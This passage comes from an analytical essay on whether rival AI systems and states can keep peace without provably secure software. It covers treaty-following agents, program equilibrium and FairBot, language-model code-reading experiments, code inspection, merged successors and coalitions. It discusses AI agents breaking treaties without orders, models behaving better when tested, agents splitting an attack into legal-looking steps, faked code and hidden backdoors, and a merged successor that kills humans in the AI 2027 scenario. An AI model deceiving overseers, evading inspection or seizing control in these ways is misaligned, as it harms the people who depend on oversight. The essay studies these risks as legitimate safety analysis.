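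The proposal responds to a real danger that an ordinary agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. The other side would have no way of knowing whether the agent had been told to do it. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines went along with people who wanted to cheat much more often than other people did. It argues that agents that refuse requests to cheat would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, because the restriction would be built into the technology.

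But the other side still has to verify that a government actually uses the treaty-following agents and hasn't hidden others in a secret data centre. The paper accepts that this problem is unsolved. It suggests checking that nobody has altered an approved model's weights, or making agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgements.

The agents' reasoning is another weak point. Language models can interpret treaties well, and AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior marks. But a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its answer, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A group of agents could also divide a forbidden operation into steps that each look legal. One agent might map a network, another test its passwords and a third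 write a program, so that no single agent is responsible for the attack.

The three proposals compare as follows. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has tried any of them between hostile states.

| Proposal | What it observes | How quickly it detects a violation | What rivals must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' six methods | Large-scale training and use of AI, and what insiders report | Hours to days for attached devices, possibly years for whistleblowers | That the methods don't all fail together, and that no large data centre is hidden |
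| Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processors | Where chips are and what computations they run | Minutes to days if reports are continuous | The design, the factory, the enclosure and the count of ordinary chips |
| Treaty-following agents | Their own goals and planned actions | Before the act, if the agent works as intended | That the rival uses these agents and no others, and that they can't be tricked |

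### What an agreement between rivals could cover

Rivals can monitor conduct and computing power, but not whether someone knows of an exploit. An attack leaves traces on the victim's machines, and a training run uses chips and electricity, but knowledge of a flaw can stay hidden until somebody uses it. Detection may then come too late, since an attack that takes ten minutes leaves no time for the diplomatic complaints and countermeasures that adequate verification relies on.

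An agreement can still make an exploit less valuable to its owner. Suppose monitored limits on military AI reduced W, the gain from a successful attack, from 300 to 150. With V at 100 and L at 200 as before, the stability threshold would rise from 0.6 to 300/350, or about 0.86. A rival would then attack only if it believed its chance of success was above that threshold. The limits would have this effect even if nobody learned anything about anyone's exploits. Rules that helped victims identify their attackers would have a similar effect by raising L.

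This counts against premise 5 in the ordinary case, because it makes an agreement more stable without proving that anyone's software is secure. It helps much less when the prize is enormous. If W were 30,000, halving it would raise the threshold only from about 0.01 to about 0.02, and the rivals would still need to be almost certain that no attack could succeed.

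## AI systems that inspect or merge with each other

Premise 5 also has to rule out arrangements that only AI systems could make. An AI system is software, so it might be able to give a rival a copy of itself to examine, which a government can't do with its leaders' minds. Two AI systems might also replace themselves with one that they had designed together. If either arrangement kept the peace, rivals might not need proof that nobody could break into them.

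### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text first. Suppose both players submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the agreement. Otherwise, break it.*

The two programs' texts match, so both keep the agreement and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program breaks the agreement, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

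Program equilibrium works even if the game is played only once, and the victim doesn't have to survive an attack to respond to it. The gunslingers would have no problem if each could read the other's intention to shoot before either drew. Program equilibrium could also keep the peace between rivals whose exploits would almost certainly work, because a rival that chose to attack would no longer face a peaceful opponent. It is therefore a more serious challenge to premise 5 than arms control, which helped mainly when attacks were fairly likely to fail.

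But peace that depends on matching text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one program gains a comment, which doesn't change what it does, the other will defect. Two companies would never run identical AI systems, and even identical systems would stop matching as soon as one company patched its own.

### Cooperation by proof

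Bárász, Christiano and colleagues found a way around this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, keeps the agreement if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will keep it too, and breaks it otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements, because it never keeps the agreement with a program that will break it.

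It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove about it, and so on. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. It states that if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies this to two copies of FairBot, and the argument also works for two FairBots with different text. Here S is the statement "both programs keep the agreement".

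1. Suppose a proof of S exists.
2. Each FairBot would find it and would then have a proof that the other will keep the agreement.
3. Each would therefore keep the agreement, so S would be true.
4. These steps use only the text of the programs, so the logical system can follow them too. It can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove S.
6. Each FairBot finds that proof and keeps the agreement.

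The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence, L, defined as "if L is provable, then S is true". If L were provable, the system could confirm this by checking the proof, then combine that fact with L to prove S. By step 4, S would then be true. The system has therefore shown that if L is provable, S is true. This is L itself, so the system has proved L, and S follows.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots still cooperate if each gives up after checking all proofs up to a large enough length limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirmed this and many related results in Lean.

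They also identified pairs of programs whose behaviour nobody can yet predict. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular blacklisted program, and cooperates if it finds none. It will cooperate with FairBot because its search will fail. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove that the search fails, and whether that proof is short enough for it to find depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Two programs built to cooperate could therefore fail to do so because one couldn't prove in time that the other was harmless.

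### Experiments with language models

In a 2013 tournament, people submitted programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models read code much better than those programs did. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each would always cooperate with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers had scrambled every name in the code. Its errors were on programs that nobody had written to fool it. Newer models would probably do better, but people who write deceptive programs would probably improve too.

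Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, and let each copy read its opponent's last program before writing the next. Copies instructed to deceive tried to mislead and exploit their opponents, but didn't score much better than those opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, a population of cooperators was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceivers. The programs also relied less on reading code after the first round, as the models learned from how their opponents had behaved. Rivals could not learn this way if the first attack might be decisive.

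Glass replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally with another or keep everything, and a language model reads both players' strategies and works out what the first would do. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share with anyone who would share with you. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping everything came last. When both players used the winning strategy, it would have been logically consistent for the model to rule either that both share or that both keep everything. It ruled that they share, but no theorem guaranteed this, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of FairBot cooperate.

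In both experiments, each player could be certain that the strategy it read was the one its opponent would use, but rival AI systems would not have that certainty.

### Showing the true code

A rival could show peaceful code and run different code. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AI systems might let others inspect copies of them. If full disclosure would reveal a dangerous vulnerability, each side could send a copy to inspect the other's and report back only what was needed to reach a deal. This would ease the trade-off between disclosure and security that made states refuse inspectors.

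The essay belongs to a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* A reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy of an agent's code from a fake. DiGiovanni and Clifton agreed that this was an important question and that the case for optimism could be overstated. They knew of plenty of research on programs that read each other, but none that explained how one agent could get good evidence that it had the other's actual code. They thought advanced AI systems might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but might also find new ways to deceive each other, and it was unclear which ability would grow faster.

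Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that if each player can always change what its program does without the other noticing, reading each other's code makes no new stable outcome possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players go back to defecting.

Inspection can help keep an agreement stable even if it misses some fakes. In the earlier model, peace is worth 100, a successful attack gains 300 and a failed one loses 200. If an exploit has a 0.8 chance of working, attacking an unsuspecting rival is worth 200 on average. Suppose a system shows its rival peaceful code but runs code that attacks. If the rival detects the switch with probability d and then ensures that the attacker gains nothing, the deception is worth (1 − d) × 200 on average, which is less than peace if d is above 0.5. Inspection that catches 60% of fakes could therefore keep the agreement stable even though the exploit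 would probably work. But if a successful attack gains 30,000, inspection would have to catch about 99.6%.

Duclaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that varied how much eight programs could learn about each other. When a program had to be at least 80% sure of its opponent before cooperating, full cooperation was impossible when inspection removed 47% of its uncertainty, but possible at 48%. Programs that insisted on certainty could cooperate only if they could identify their opponents perfectly. A rival that expected one mistake to destroy it would probably be closer to the programs that insisted on certainty.

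Attestation would not be enough even if the owner couldn't forge it, because a rival could keep a more aggressive copy on another machine. The copies would also have to meet on a computer that released only the agreed findings. If the only finding were a yes or no, the computer could run a very small program, and the rivals could prove that it leaked nothing more. They would then need provable security for one jointly built machine, which is much easier than proving their whole systems secure, but they would still have to find out whether the copies were genuine.

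### When the minds are neural networks

FairBot can reason about another program because both are short and precise, which leading AI models are not. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä notes that early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AI to have an elegant design that other systems could check. If it instead comes from training large neural networks, rivals may find each other as hard to interpret as brains. Biologists know how all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, yet mostly can't explain how they produce its behaviour. Humans share an evolutionary history that helps them judge each other's honesty, but separately trained AI systems might lack a similar common background. Some backdoors in neural networks could also escape any practical inspection.

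Leskelä thinks AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, since that would help them make deals. But inspecting a redesigned system would not reveal what it had done before the redesign. For example, it might have set up a hidden machine to attack its rival a year later, then erased its memory of doing so.

Clifton adds that a rival in a race may not have time for such a redesign. Early AI systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's workings. Events in 2026 fit that order, because AI models were finding exploits in well-tested software while nobody could reliably read a leading model's intentions. Mutual inspection may therefore arrive after the period when rivals need it most.

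Leskelä also considers networks of trust. If system A can read system B because they share many parts, and B trusts system C because of their history, A and C could make agreements through B. This works best when the chain is short. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of two links is 81% reliable and a chain of five is only 59% reliable.

### Merging into a joint successor

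Wei Dai, who was pessimistic about computer security, also proposed that AI systems with different goals could merge. They would build a new system together, give it a goal that combined theirs, transfer everything they owned to it and shut themselves down. Clifton describes a similar "value handshake", in which the successor's goal is to carry out a treaty.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B, and the war would destroy 20% of what they own together. A can expect 48% of the original total from fighting, and B can expect 32%. If they build a successor that devotes 60% of everything to A's goals and 40% to B's, both do better. Neither has to accept a copy that the other supplies, because both watch the successor being built. Merging would also solve Powell's problem of shifting power, because the two rivals would no longer exist and neither could grow stronger than the other.

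The successor would have to be very secure, however, because anyone who took control of it would gain everything that both rivals had owned. The most dangerous attackers would be hidden copies of A and B, which would know its design thoroughly because they had helped to write it. If A had put a flaw in the design without B noticing, A could pretend to shut down and then use the flaw to seize the successor. Transferring property in stages would limit what A could gain by cheating early, but A could still seize everything once the transfer was complete.

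If the rivals built the successor from scratch, they could choose simple hardware, keep it on a few machines and write its software so that its security was easier to prove. But the chips would have to come from a factory that neither rival could secretly influence. If the successor was a neural network, the rivals could prove that nobody had altered its weights but not that it would pursue the agreed goal. Merging therefore moves the need for provable security to the successor and its hardware, where security is probably easier to prove, although the stakes are higher.

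In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American and Chinese AI systems merge by negotiating a treaty that replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The two countries scrap their old chips and install new ones that reveal tampering and can run only Consensus-1. The successor combines the goals of the two AI systems, neither of which cares about people, though the public believes it will serve both countries. The AI systems trust Consensus-1 because they designed it together, whereas humans, whom it later kills, trust it only because they trusted the systems that built it.

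A story can't show that such a merger would work, but this one is realistic about the hardware, since the treaty depends on using special chips and removing every old chip. It also illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that AI systems could live in peace with each other without benefiting humans. The owners of rival systems would need their own way to check a successor, and might reasonably refuse a merger that only the AI systems could understand.

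### Coalitions and enforcers

Rivals could also rely on others to punish an attacker. Suppose one of ten equal rivals has an exploit that is certain to disable another. The attack is worth 300 to it, and peace is worth 100. If each of the remaining eight can do 30 worth of damage to the attacker, together they can reduce its gain to 60, which makes peace the better choice. Because the victim doesn't have to survive or retaliate, this deterrent is especially useful for autonomous systems whose only weapons are software. It also doesn't require any of them to prove that its software is secure.

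At least seven of the eight have to join in, because six would leave the attacker with 120. Each has a reason to leave the burden to the others. They also have to identify the attacker, and they need to run different software from one another so that one flaw can't disable them all.

Members must also agree on who deserves punishment. Two of Glass's strategies shared with cooperators and took from exploiters, but differed in how they treated players who shared with everyone. The first punished these players for supporting exploiters and the second defended them, so the two strategies punished each other. In simulations where successful strategies spread quickly, about 80% of starting populations ended up with the first strategy and 20% with the second, and total welfare was almost the same under both. AI rivals could easily have similar disputes, for example over whether to punish a member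 that had refused to join in an earlier punishment.

A coalition can also become a threat. If seven rivals are strong enough to punish any attacker, they are probably strong enough to rob the other three. A shifting coalition may keep its members in check, because each of them could be the next victim. A permanent coalition under a single command could do as it liked. It might keep the peace, but its members would no longer be rivals in the sense used here, since a stronger authority would restrain them. Premise 1 applies only where there is no enforcer, so a permanent enforcer would remove the apparent need for proof.

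Leskelä considers a compromise, an arbitrator that judges whether promises are sincere but never punishes anyone. The rivals would build it together and supply its computing power, so that none of them could secretly bias it. But to see through their deceptions, it would have to be far more capable than any of them and keep growing as they improved. Such a system could probably take over, so the rivals would need very strong evidence that it never would. Nobody can yet provide such evidence for a large neural network.
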